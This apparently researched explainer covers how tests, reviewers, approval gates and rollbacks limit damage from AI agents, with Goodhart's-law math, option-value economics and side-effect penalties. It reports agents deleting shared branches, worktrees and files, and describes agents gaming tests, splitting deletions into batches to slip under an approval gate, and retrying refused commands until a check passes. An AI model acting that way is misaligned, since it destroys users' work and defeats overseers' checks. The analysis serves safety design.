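# How tests, reviewers, approval gates and rollbacks limit the damage AI agents do

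## What are side effects, and when can an error be undone?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running commands on a computer or calling online services. A chatbot can draft an email for a person to send, but an agent with access to the mail account can send it itself. Companies now let agents edit source code, query databases, configure cloud servers and make payments, so an agent's mistake can take effect in a working system before anyone sees it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a survey of 177,436 publicly available agent tools, cites incidents in which agents deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Developers try to limit such damage with tests, reviewers, approval gates and rollbacks. How much they need from each depends heavily on whether anyone can repair an error afterward, which varies by action.

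### From a request to a changed system

Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from an internal incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in git, the program most software teams use to track versions of their code. Some branches exist only on a developer's own computer, while others are on a server the whole team uses. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to select names, and issued a command to delete the matches. The user may have wanted to delete only the branches on their own machine.

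The listing and the deletion were each a tool call, which is a single action that an agent requests, such as a file edit, a database query or a sent message. The agent's language model only produces text. Other software treats part of that text as a request, carries it out and returns the output to the model, which then produces the next request. The listing didn't change the server, but the deletion removed branches that other people may have been using.

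A side effect is a change an action causes beyond the result someone asked for. If the user only wanted to clean up their laptop, every branch the agent deleted from the server was a side effect. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for how many systems, records or people a single action can affect. Deleting a local branch affects one developer's copy, while deleting every server branch that matches a pattern affects everyone who works from that server, and a looser pattern can delete more branches. Anthropic lists misjudging the blast radius among the main reasons agents take dangerous actions, as when an agent treats a shared resource as a test resource or someone else's branch as its own.

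Researchers studied side effects well before agents had access to company servers. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments for learning agents, includes one modelled on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. The score drops by 5 points if the agent leaves a box against a wall and by 10 if it leaves the box in a corner. A box against a wall can still slide along it, but a box in a corner is stuck, so the penalty is larger when the error leaves less room for repair.

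Counting side effects also requires a baseline to compare against. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) separates the choice of baseline from the choice of how to measure departures from it. The baseline could be, for example, the world as it was before the agent started, or as it would be now if the agent had done nothing. These are usually the same on a computer that nobody else uses, but they differ on a shared server because colleagues keep working while the agent does. The difference matters when someone tries to undo the agent's work.

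### Restoration, compensation and irreversible effects

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides the state of a running agent into two layers. The first is the agent's own state, which consists of its context (the text the model currently has to work from) and any information it has gathered. A developer can always reset this layer by cutting the context back to an earlier point. The second is the state of the outside world, which a developer can only partly reset. In the branch example, the user could erase the last ten minutes of the session and the agent would continue as if it had never issued the deletion, but the branches would still be missing. The reset might even make recovery harder, since it could discard the agent's list of what it had deleted.

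Changes to the world differ in how far anyone can reverse them. The easiest case is an edit to a private file. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- There is a full record of the earlier state, either in a version history or in a copy that someone made beforehand.
- Whoever is undoing the action already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help.
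- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A file edit with a saved copy usually meets all of these conditions. An audit log might meet only the first, because even a complete record of what changed doesn't provide a way to undo it.

Suppose an agent pays an invoice twice. The supplier can refund the duplicate, but a refund is a compensating action, meaning a later action that makes up for an earlier one without restoring the exact prior state. Both transfers stay on record, the payer went without the money for some days, and the bank may have charged a fee. Whether the refund is good enough depends on what happened before it arrived. If the duplicate payment emptied the account and a rent payment then failed, the refund does not undo the missed rent. Waghmare and Sufi warn that having a refund function does not show that all the consequences are bounded. A refund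 that the supplier can refuse is also a weaker remedy than one the payer can trigger alone. Zhai and colleagues place a settled financial transaction among the actions that have no remedy at all.

An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo or acceptably compensate for with the means available. A sent email is a common example, though sources disagree on whether it qualifies. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses an email to a customer as its example. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete the stored message.

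Much of this disagreement depends on what the email contained. If an agent sends a customer the wrong meeting time, a second email fixes nearly everything. If it sends one customer's medical history to another, no later message can make the recipient forget it. A rule that puts all emails in one class will therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others. If a developer has to pick one class in advance, the stricter one seems safer, because an agent that misjudged the recipient may well misjudge the contents too.

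The phrase "with the means available" matters in this definition because the same command can be reversible in one setting and permanent in another. A deleted database table can be restored from a recent backup, but is lost permanently if there is none. A developer at Mergify, a company that sells software for merging code, described a case in which one command had both kinds of effect. The developer had agreed to let an agent clean up worktrees, which are extra working folders that let a programmer keep several branches open at once. Git normally won't remove a worktree that holds uncommitted changes, meaning changes not yet saved into git's history, but the agent used an option that forces removal and deleted all 29. The committed work survived on the branches, but the uncommitted changes were lost.

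Undoing an action can also have side effects. If an agent changes a file on Monday and a colleague adds a paragraph on Tuesday, restoring Sunday's copy removes the colleague's paragraph along with the agent's mistake. Waghmare and Sufi point out that such a restoration can count as successful, because the file exactly matches its earlier state, and still destroy legitimate work. People usually want the file as it would be if the agent had never touched it, and a saved copy is only a substitute for that.

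### Why reversibility differs from severity

Reversibility is how far anyone can repair an action's effects, and severity is how much harm the action does. Irreversibility and serious harm often go together, but either can occur without the other. An agent that takes a hospital's appointment system offline for an afternoon may do serious harm, even if engineers later restore every record. If an agent sends a newsletter with a misspelt headline, nobody can take it back, but the error hardly matters. Waghmare and Sufi separate reversibility from severity because an action that someone can compensate for may still hurt people before the compensation arrives.

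The size of an error is also a poor guide to whether it can be undone. A developer's account on the blog of the software company Karakun (2026) describes an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 that committed changes to two code repositories without inspecting them, deleting 151 files from one and 723 from the other. The agent later obtained full copies and restored both repositories, with no permanent loss of data. The Mergify developer lost only a set of unfinished edits but could not recover them.

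An irreversible action is not necessarily an error. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. The paper uses this example to argue against simply rewarding an agent for being able to return to its starting state. Once the task itself makes that return impossible, the reward gives the agent no reason to avoid further irreversible steps that the task does not need. Anyone who writes rules for an office agent faces the same difficulty. A ban on irreversible actions would prevent accidents, but it would also stop the agent from sending an invoice when asked to.

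Reversibility matters for safety mainly because it determines how late people can catch an error. If they can easily undo the error, they can catch it after the action, as long as they do so before the damage spreads or the backup expires. When an error cannot be undone, something has to stop the action beforehand.

### The four controls, and Goodhart's law

A test checks an agent's work against conditions set in advance, such as whether a program returns the right answer for a given input. A reviewer is a person or a model that judges a proposed action or finished work. At a gate, software holds an action until a rule, a model or a person allows it. A rollback returns a system to an earlier state after an action.

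Tests, reviewers and gates are all checks that an action or a piece of work must pass. A check's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. A gate that blocked every deletion would have stopped the agent from deleting the branches, but it would also have blocked every deletion that users wanted.

In practice developers combine the controls. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model acts as both reviewer and approval gate. It judges the riskier tool calls before they run and blocks those it classes as dangerous. In February 2026 Claude Code's default settings still required users to approve each action by hand. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14, 2026.

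Each control relies on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Passing tests stand in for working software, a reviewer's approval for a good decision, and a saved copy for the state people want back. Proxies can mislead even when nobody is trying to exploit them. In the Karakun case, git commands that deleted 874 files correctly returned an exit code of zero, the standard signal that a command has run without error.

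A measure also becomes less reliable once people use it as a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once someone relies on it for control. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities. Her example was exam results, which distinguish less well between students as everyone comes to expect good ones. For agents, the equivalent pressure arises when developers train a model to pass a test, or let it try repeatedly and keep whichever attempt passes.

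### How often agents take irreversible actions

In the largest published measurement, Anthropic reported in February 2026 on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public programming interface, which other companies use to build products on Claude. About 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. About 73% of the calls appeared to have some human involvement, and 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval.

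A share of 0.8% is about 8 irreversible actions in every 1,000 calls, or roughly 8,000 in the sample. Even this small share adds up, because agents make a great many calls. An agent that made 100 calls during a task would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action if such actions were spread evenly and independently, but they are almost certainly not spread evenly. An agent that edits code in a private folder may go for weeks without one, while an agent that answers customers' emails takes one with every reply. A company therefore can't learn much about its own agents from the average. Many of the irreversible actions were presumably what the user had asked for, so the share is not an error rate.

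The study has several limitations. Claude did the labelling, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the data by hand. Where they could check the labels, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved but sometimes found a human where there was none, so the 73% is best read as an upper bound. Some of the actions may have been simulated. Anthropic could not tell whether an order for a financial trade had led to a real trade, and it believed that many of the apparent data thefts were security evaluations. The researchers also had to judge each call on its own, so they could miss damage done by a series of calls, such as when an agent deletes the old backups and later overwrites the original.

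The three percentages also describe the sample as a whole, so they don't show how many of the irreversible calls had a person watching. Somewhat worryingly, human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

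The tools agents use are shifting towards ones that can change things. Stein sorted tools by whether they let an agent read data, analyse it or modify something outside itself, and found that the last group's share of downloads grew from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of these tools were for medium-stakes work, such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions were growing quickly. Downloads measure how often people install a tool, not how often agents call it, and Stein cautions that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

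## Why does a check lose value once agents are selected to pass it?

A check that is reliable on ordinary work can become unreliable once training or repeated attempts have selected the work for passing it. This selection favors any work that passes, including bad work that the check mistakenly accepts, so the results are no longer a fair sample of what the agent does.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

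In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four ways that optimizing for a proxy can break its link to the goal. They call them regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional form appears whenever someone picks the top scorer. If a developer asks an agent for twenty versions of a fix and keeps the one a reviewer scores highest, the winner is probably a decent fix that the reviewer also overrated, because every score mixes real quality with error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable, because any inexact measure produces it.

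In the extremal form, selection pushes the work into a range where nobody has checked that the proxy still tracks the goal. Suppose a company rates a clean-up agent by how much disk space it frees. At first the agent raises its rating by deleting temporary files, which is what the company wants. Once those run out, it can raise its rating only by deleting backups and project data. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with agents that are part of the world they act on, notes that this form is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour changes sharply as optimization grows stronger.

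The causal form arises when someone raises the measure directly without changing its usual cause. A team might notice that code changes with long written explanations lead to fewer outages, because careful engineers tend to write long explanations. If the team instructs its agent to explain every change at length, the explanations get longer but the code stays the same. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a model trained to score answers uses length as a sign of quality, so selecting answers by its scores produces longer answers that are no better.

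In the adversarial form, the agent's goal differs from that of whoever set the check. Suppose a gate holds any deletion of more than 100 files for approval, and developers have trained the agent to finish tasks quickly. The agent may learn to delete 99 files at a time, without intending to deceive anyone, because batches that don't need approval finish sooner. Manheim and Garrabrant call cases where an incentive backfires in this way "cobra effects", after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out adversarial effects because the models it studied were too weak to produce them. It warned that its findings might not hold for stronger models, and agents have since learned to exploit software tests.

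*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's earlier version of the taxonomy, objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad and that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's law was originally about. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that their categories don't match the original discussion. The distinctions still help in choosing a remedy. For example, a more precise score reduces the regressional problem but doesn't stop an agent from splitting its deletions into batches.

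### Why the highest score overstates the work

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let a piece of work have the score U = V + E, where V is its true value and E is the error in the score. Assume that V and E are independent and normally distributed (each follows a bell curve), both with a mean of zero.

Under these assumptions the expected value of V is a fixed fraction b of the score. The right b leaves a remainder, V − bU, that has no remaining relationship with the score, which means that their covariance is zero:

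cov(V, U) − b × var(U) = 0

Because V and E are independent, cov(V, U) equals var(V), and var(U) equals var(V) + var(E). Solving for b gives

expected V at score u = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so work that scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5. The other 1.5 is, on average, error. A developer who wants work with an expected true value of 3 has to look for a score of 6. With both variances at 1, about 1 candidate in 60 scores 3 or more, but only about 1 in 90,000 scores 6 or more.

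Regressional error is fairly harmless if people allow for it. *Embedded Agency* suggests correcting for it with Bayes' rule, which here means multiplying each score by the fraction above. This doesn't change the ranking of candidates, and as *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) points out, each extra point of score still adds the same amount of true value. But the correction requires estimates of both variances, which a developer can only get from a sample of work whose real quality someone has established by other means.

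The assumption that the average candidate is worth zero also matters, because most changes to a working system may well make it worse. If the average proposed change has a true value of −1 and the variances are still equal, a change that scores +0.5 has an expected value of −0.25. A gate that accepts every positive score would then let through changes scoring between 0 and 1, which do harm on average, even though the gate's errors are unbiased. The threshold would have to be at least 1 to keep out every change with a negative expected value.

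### Why rare, large errors are worse

If a check's errors are normally distributed, very large errors are extremely rare, so a very high score most likely means that the work was rather good and the error rather favourable. Extreme values are much more common in heavy-tailed distributions. When two heavy-tailed quantities add up to a large total, usually one of them is huge and the other is ordinary. If the errors have a heavier tail than the quality of the work, a very high score is therefore usually the result of a very large error.

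A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose the true value of an output follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A model reviewer's score equals this value except in one case in 1,000, when a quirk of the output adds 10 points. The table gives the results for increasingly strict pass marks.

| Score must exceed | Average true value of what passes | Share that passed because of the quirk |
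|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.9 | 43% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.0 | over 99.9% |

At first, raising the pass mark improves the work that gets through, but raising it too far removes the benefit. At a pass mark of 5, the work that passes is no better than work chosen at random. The reviewer is equally accurate in every row, so an audit of its scores on ordinary work would probably find nothing wrong.

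Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. If error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the pass mark rises, the average true value of what passes falls back to the average for unselected candidates. If the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the average keeps rising with the pass mark.

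El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reached a similar conclusion by examining how well a measure predicts the goal among the top scorers. If the measure's errors are normally distributed, its usefulness fades very slowly as selection tightens. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation among top scorers turns negative, and pushing the score higher makes results worse. As a rough limit for such cases, they suggest that a measure with a 0.9 correlation with the goal shouldn't be used to select fewer than about the top half of candidates, and that selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995.

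It is less clear which kind of error real checks have. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are models trained to predict how people would rate a text. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though the results for random strings of text were ambiguous. Both models were small by current standards and scored text rather than actions. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the error is light-tailed. Several of the paper's theorems require error and true value to be independent, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably not the case in practice.

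### What happens when an agent can try again

Suppose a check independently misses each bad action 5% of the time, and an agent makes ten bad attempts. The chance that the check stops all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%. With 50 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through rises to about 92%. To keep that risk to 5% over ten attempts, the check would need a miss rate of about 0.5% per attempt.

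Real attempts aren't independent, so the true risk can be lower or higher. If a gate applies a fixed rule, an agent that submits the same command ten times gets the same result each time. A 5% miss rate then means the rule misses one kind of bad action in twenty, and repeating the command doesn't increase the risk.

The risk is higher if the agent learns from each refusal. An error message often explains what triggered the refusal, and an agent trying to finish its task will change that part. Suppose the chance of passing starts at 5% and rises by 5 percentage points with each attempt, reaching 50% on the tenth. The chance that at least one of the ten attempts passes is then about 97%. The agent may only be trying to fix what it takes to be a fault in its command, but the effect is the same as if it were deliberately looking for a gap in the check.

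A miss rate measured on single attempts doesn't show how well the check will perform when agents can retry. To measure that, an evaluator would have to let the agent see the refusals and respond to them, then record how often a bad action eventually passes. Adding more checks also helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Two reviewers who each miss 5% of bad actions would together miss only 0.25% if their mistakes were unrelated, but still 5% if they missed the same actions.

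### Why damage gathers where the check does not look

The examples so far have treated quality as a single number, but an agent's work usually has several aspects, and a check covers only some of them. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the human version of this problem in 1991. If an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, a worker with limited time will shift effort towards those. A stronger reward for the measured tasks can therefore lead the worker to do the others less well.

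*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the argument to AI. In its model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality. The agent is motivated partly by what people want, which covers every dimension, and partly by the evaluation, which rewards only the dimensions it measures.

For example, suppose an agent moves a company's data to a new database. The company cares equally about whether the new database works, which tests measure, and whether there is a usable backup of the old one, which nothing measures. Suppose also that the quality of each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and that the agent's behaviour depends half on the tests and half on the company's real priorities. The agent then gives the backup half as much weight as the new database, so it puts 80% of its effort into the database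 and 20% into the backup. Compared with an even split, which would be best for the company, the quality of the database is 26% higher and that of the backup is 37% lower.

Total quality in this example falls by only 5% because, in the model, gains in one respect offset losses in another. That is often reasonable, but not for something like a backup, which determines whether anyone can repair a later mistake. If developers test only whether the task was finished, the agent has the least reason to spend effort making its errors recoverable.

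Wang and Huang prove that when an evaluation covers only some dimensions of quality, the agent usually puts less effort into the others than it ideally should, and never more, and the overall result is worse than it could have been. They also show that coverage shrinks towards zero as an agent gets more tools, provided that spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Coverage shrinks because each pair of tools that interacts can go wrong in its own way, and ten tools form 45 pairs while a hundred form 4,950.

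The paper calls the assumptions behind both proofs undeniable, which seems too strong. The result about tools assumes that a fixed share of all pairs adds a separate dimension of quality. The paper also claims that distortion keeps growing as coverage shrinks, but the proof cites a relationship that the earlier result doesn't establish. The claim fails in the square-root example. If one dimension stays measured while the number of equally important unmeasured ones grows from 1 to 99, the loss in total quality falls from 5% to about 0.5%, because the measured dimension gets a smaller share of the effort. Low coverage is a reason for concern, but it isn't enough by itself to predict how much damage to expect.

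Wang and Huang address the objection that a single reviewer could cover everything by judging the whole job. They reply that an overall score gives the agent only one number to respond to, whatever the reviewer considered in reaching it. This is not entirely convincing, since a single number that weighed every aspect as people do would direct effort correctly, though a reviewer that does this is difficult to build. Wang and Huang also concede that unmeasured quality suffers less when it depends on the same effort as measured quality, as when careful reasoning makes a program both correct and easier to maintain.

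The paper presents its more alarming claims as conjectures. It suggests that above some level of capability an agent would begin to spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate, and that within some range a more capable agent could leave its users worse off. It gives a partial argument for this but no proof. It contains no experiments, but it proposes giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring whether the unevaluated parts of its work get worse.

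### An agent that rewrites itself to pass a gate

*A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent* (Haipeng Wang, 2026) reports a small experiment in which selection happens over many rounds. The agent shops in WebShop, a simulated online store, here with 1,000 products, and earns a score between 0 and 1 for how well its purchase matches a request. Its behaviour depends on a library of small plugins, each with four settings, such as the lowest and highest price to consider. In each round, a language model reviews the results and proposes changes to the settings. A gate then tests the changed library on 20 shopping tasks set aside for the purpose and accepts the change only if the new library scores higher than the current one.

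Wang ran this loop six times, using libraries of 5, 50 and 500 plugins with two random seeds each, for ten rounds per run. Pooled over the six runs, he reports that the agent gained 0.0064 on the gate's own tasks but lost 0.0486 on 60 fresh tasks drawn from the same store. He reads this as an early sign of Goodhart's law.

The evidence is weak because it comes from only six runs with one model and one type of task, and Wang gives no confidence interval for either figure. The two figures also may not be comparable. The paper's table covers runs made after Wang corrected a fault in the gate. In those runs, scores on the gate's tasks rose by about 0.12 per run on average, far more than 0.0064. The 0.0064 figure matches the total gain from a set of runs before the correction, divided by the 60 rounds. If that is where it came from, the paper compares a gain per round under the old gate with a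 change over whole runs.

The task sets are small enough to make Wang's argument that noise couldn't produce opposite signs at these magnitudes doubtful. For a score that averages about 0.2, the standard error can be as large as 0.09 over 20 tasks and 0.05 over 60 tasks, and the latter is about the size of the reported loss. Some changes may also have been accepted through luck in which 20 tasks the gate used. That would be the regressional form again, but regression alone would normally only shrink a gain, so a real loss needs a further cause. Possibly the average proposed change was harmful, so that changes that passed narrowly did damage on balance.

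The study's design is more useful than its result. A score on the gate's own tasks can't reveal this kind of failure, because the gate accepts only changes that raise that score, so Wang also had to score the agent on separate tasks that had played no part in the selection. He suggests monitoring the gap between the two scores and replacing the gate's tasks from time to time, since a fixed set becomes less informative as the agent adapts to it. Anyone who trains or tunes an agent against a check could do the same, as long as the separate tasks never influence which version they keep.

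### Is a weak check still better than none?

An imperfect check still stops some bad actions, and in many cases that makes it better than no check. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes that if a check's errors are independent of true value, selecting for high scores never does worse on average than choosing at random. In the heavy-tailed case, the benefit disappears but doesn't turn into a loss.

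Without independence, selecting plans by score can do worse than picking at random, even if the check has no overall bias. Suppose an agent produces 100 plans. Ninety are modest, with a true value of 1 each, and the reviewer scores them correctly. Ten are drastic, with a true value of −5 each, and are so hard to judge that the reviewer scores half of them 8 points too high and half 8 points too low. A plan picked at random has an average value of 0.4. But if the developer accepts only plans that score above 2, the only ones that pass are the five overrated drastic plans, each worth −5. Something like this is plausible for agents, because plans with large effects are often harder to evaluate.

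The objection also assumes that people would let the agent do the same things with or without the check. But companies often add a check so that they can stop watching each action or give the agent wider access. A check that misses 5% of harmful actions cuts the number that get through to a twentieth, but if the company then lets the agent take twenty times as many actions of the same kind, as many harmful ones get through as before. If the company also gives the agent access to systems where mistakes are permanent, it can end up worse off than if it had kept the agent more limited and added no check.

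A weak check's value therefore depends on whether someone can undo the errors it misses. If an agent gets a bad edit past a test and someone can restore the file, the company loses a little time and learns about a gap in the test. But if the agent gets a bad deletion past a gate on its tenth attempt and there is no backup, the data is lost even though the gate refused the first nine attempts.

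## What is it worth to keep an action reversible?

The method for valuing reversibility comes from two papers in environmental economics on when to give up something that nobody can restore. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies the development of natural land, and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring road through public forests around Paris. Both conclude that people who compare only average outcomes will choose the irreversible option too often if they could learn more by waiting.

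### The option value of waiting

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with a simple model. A landowner can develop a piece of land now or preserve it and decide again later. Nobody knows yet what the land will be worth in either use, but the owner will find out before the second decision. Because development is permanent, only an owner who waits can pick whichever use turns out better.

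Let P and D be the later benefits of preserving and developing. The option value of waiting is

option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The first term is the average result if the owner chooses after learning the facts, and the second is the best average result if the owner must choose beforehand. The difference is never negative, because someone who knows the facts can always make the choice they would have made without them. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk either. Fisher also shows that it equals the value that investors place on being able to postpone a project. The proof covers all-or-nothing choices, and the conclusion doesn't always hold when people choose how much to develop.

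The option to reverse an action is worth nothing if no useful information will arrive. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, stresses this condition and treats the size of the gain as an empirical question. It cites a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than ordinary disagreements about what forests are worth. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing at once was more than 75% of the average amount people would pay for the cleanup.

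### An example: deleting a storage volume

Suppose an agent finds a cloud storage volume (a virtual disk) that seems unused. Deleting it would save $200, but there is a 1% chance that some system still depends on it, in which case the company would lose $500,000. For $50, the agent can have the cloud provider keep a recoverable copy for 30 days after the deletion.

| Choice | If unused (99%) | If in use (1%) | Average |
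|---|---|---|---|
| Delete permanently | +$200 | −$499,800 | −$4,800 |
| Delete recoverably | +$150 | −$50 | +$148 |
| Leave it alone | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The second row assumes that if the volume is in use, someone notices and restores it in time. An analyst who ignored the chance to restore it would treat the recoverable deletion as an ordinary deletion that costs $50 more. Its average would be −$4,850, making it the worst of the three instead of the best.

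The $50 buys an option worth $198 by Fisher's formula. A company that knew whether the volume was in use would gain $198 on average, while one that had to choose without knowing would do best to leave the volume alone and gain nothing. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes a legal version of the same idea, in which governments pay a premium to stay flexible while they gather information.

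The company needs only a rough estimate of the risk. With these costs, permanent deletion is the best choice only if the chance that the volume is in use is below about 0.01%. Recoverable deletion is best from there up to 75%. An agent or its developer would struggle to tell a 0.1% chance from a 5% chance, but recoverable deletion is the best choice in both cases.

The result depends much more on whether someone notices the mistake in time. A volume that holds data for an annual tax report might go unmissed for months. If people notice only 80% of such mistakes within the 30 days, the recoverable deletion loses the company about $850 on average, so the company should leave the volume alone. The deletion would break even if people noticed about 97%. A longer recovery period might therefore be worth more than a better guess about whether the volume is in use.

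### When does a review pay for itself?

The same reasoning gives a rule for reviews. A review pays when

chance of harm × loss × share of harm the reviewer catches > cost of review and delay

For the permanent deletion, a reviewer who catches 80% of the harmful cases prevents an average loss of 0.01 × $500,000 × 0.8 = $4,000, which easily justifies an hour of an engineer's time. But the deletion is still a bad idea, because it saves only $200 and the harmful cases the reviewer misses cost an average of $1,000 per deletion. The rule only shows whether taking an action with a review is better than taking it without one, so it can't be used to decide whether to take the action at all.

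By contrast, suppose an agent edits ordinary files and gets 5% of the edits wrong. That is five times the error rate for the storage volume, but restoring an old file takes only $2 worth of effort. The same reviewer would save 8 cents per edit, so a $1 review isn't worth it.

A review also adds less when the action is recoverable. If people notice 97% of mistaken deletions in time, the remaining average loss is $150, and a reviewer who catches 80% of the unnoticed ones saves $120. The true saving is probably smaller, because the reviewer may miss the same mistakes that people don't notice in time, such as the deletion of a volume used once a year.

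The reviewer's catch rate has to be measured on realistic cases, and it can fall if the agent keeps revising a refused request. False alarms add to the cost of review, since a reviewer who wrongly blocks 10% of harmless deletions gives up about $20 in savings per request. The rule uses averages, so it understates the case for review at a company that a single $500,000 loss would bankrupt.

### When waiting does harm

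Waiting can have irreversible effects too. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, but the change in climate caused by delay may also be impossible to reverse. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, adds that delay often shrinks the benefits of a good action and may eliminate the opportunity altogether.

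Suppose an agent discovers that someone has published one of the company's access keys, which lets software into its systems. The agent should revoke the key first and ask for approval afterward. Revoking the key might break a service that uses it, which is a reason to require approval, but the company can issue a new key within minutes. If there is a 2% chance each hour that an attacker uses the key to do $100,000 of damage, every hour of waiting costs $2,000 on average, and the company cannot retrieve stolen data.

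Stopping partway through a task can also be dangerous. If an approval gate pauses an agent after it has moved half of a company's orders to a new database, staff may find some orders in one system and some in the other. A reviewer would do better to examine the whole plan before the agent starts, or to review its work at points where the system can safely be left for a while.

### Putting reversibility into an agent's objective

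In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. If the reward depends only on finishing the task, the agent has no reason to avoid permanent damage elsewhere. In the 2010s, researchers began giving simple simulated agents a reason to avoid such damage.

Some of this work concerned "safe exploration", or preventing accidents while an agent is still learning. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, describes methods from 2012 and 2017 that preserve the agent's ability to return to its starting state. The agent avoids actions that would make returning too difficult, and in some versions it also learns a separate "reset" behaviour for getting back. This helps it avoid situations it can't escape, but it also rules out any task that requires a permanent change. If researchers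 penalize these actions instead of forbidding them, the penalty reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, so it gives an agent that has broken one vase no further reason to avoid breaking others.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty based on how many possibilities the agent has closed off. The agent receives its task reward minus β × d, where β sets the strength of the penalty and d is the "relative reachability" measure:

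d(c; b) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(c; x), 0)

Here c is the current state of the world, b is the baseline state used for comparison, and the sum runs over all N possible states x. R(b; x) measures how easily the agent can get from b to x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. The penalty is then the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can't reach now.

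A small example is a room of three by three squares with a box in the middle that the agent can push but not pull. The agent and box can be arranged in 72 ways, all reachable at the start. Once the box is against a wall, the agent can only slide it along that wall, which leaves 24 arrangements and gives a penalty of 48/72, or 0.67. Once the box is in a corner, only 8 arrangements remain and the penalty is 64/72, or 0.89. A penalty based only on whether the agent can return to the starting arrangement would be 1 in both cases.

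Suppose the agent earns 50 points for clearing the middle square and 2 more if the box ends up in a corner. With β below 9, the agent takes the extra points and traps the box. With β between 9 and 75, it leaves the box against a wall. Above 75, the penalty exceeds the reward for the task, and the agent does nothing. To choose β, designers therefore need a rough idea of what both the task and the lost possibilities are worth.

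Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured the loss differently. They started from the fact that designers often specify the wrong reward and correct it later, which helps only if the agent hasn't already ruined what the corrected reward depends on. This is close to Arrow and Fisher's argument, with the correction as the information that arrives later. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalizes actions that change how well it could pursue them:

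penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s. R is the reward for the actual task, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the scale is the sum of the Q values for doing nothing. Suppose three auxiliary goals would each be worth 10 points if the agent did nothing, but 2, 10 and 6 points if it pushed a box into a corner. The penalty is 8 + 0 + 4 = 12, and the scale is 30. With λ at 0.67, the value used in most of the experiments, the agent's reward falls by about 0.27.

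Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. The planning version of AUP could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world, while the learning version had no such model.

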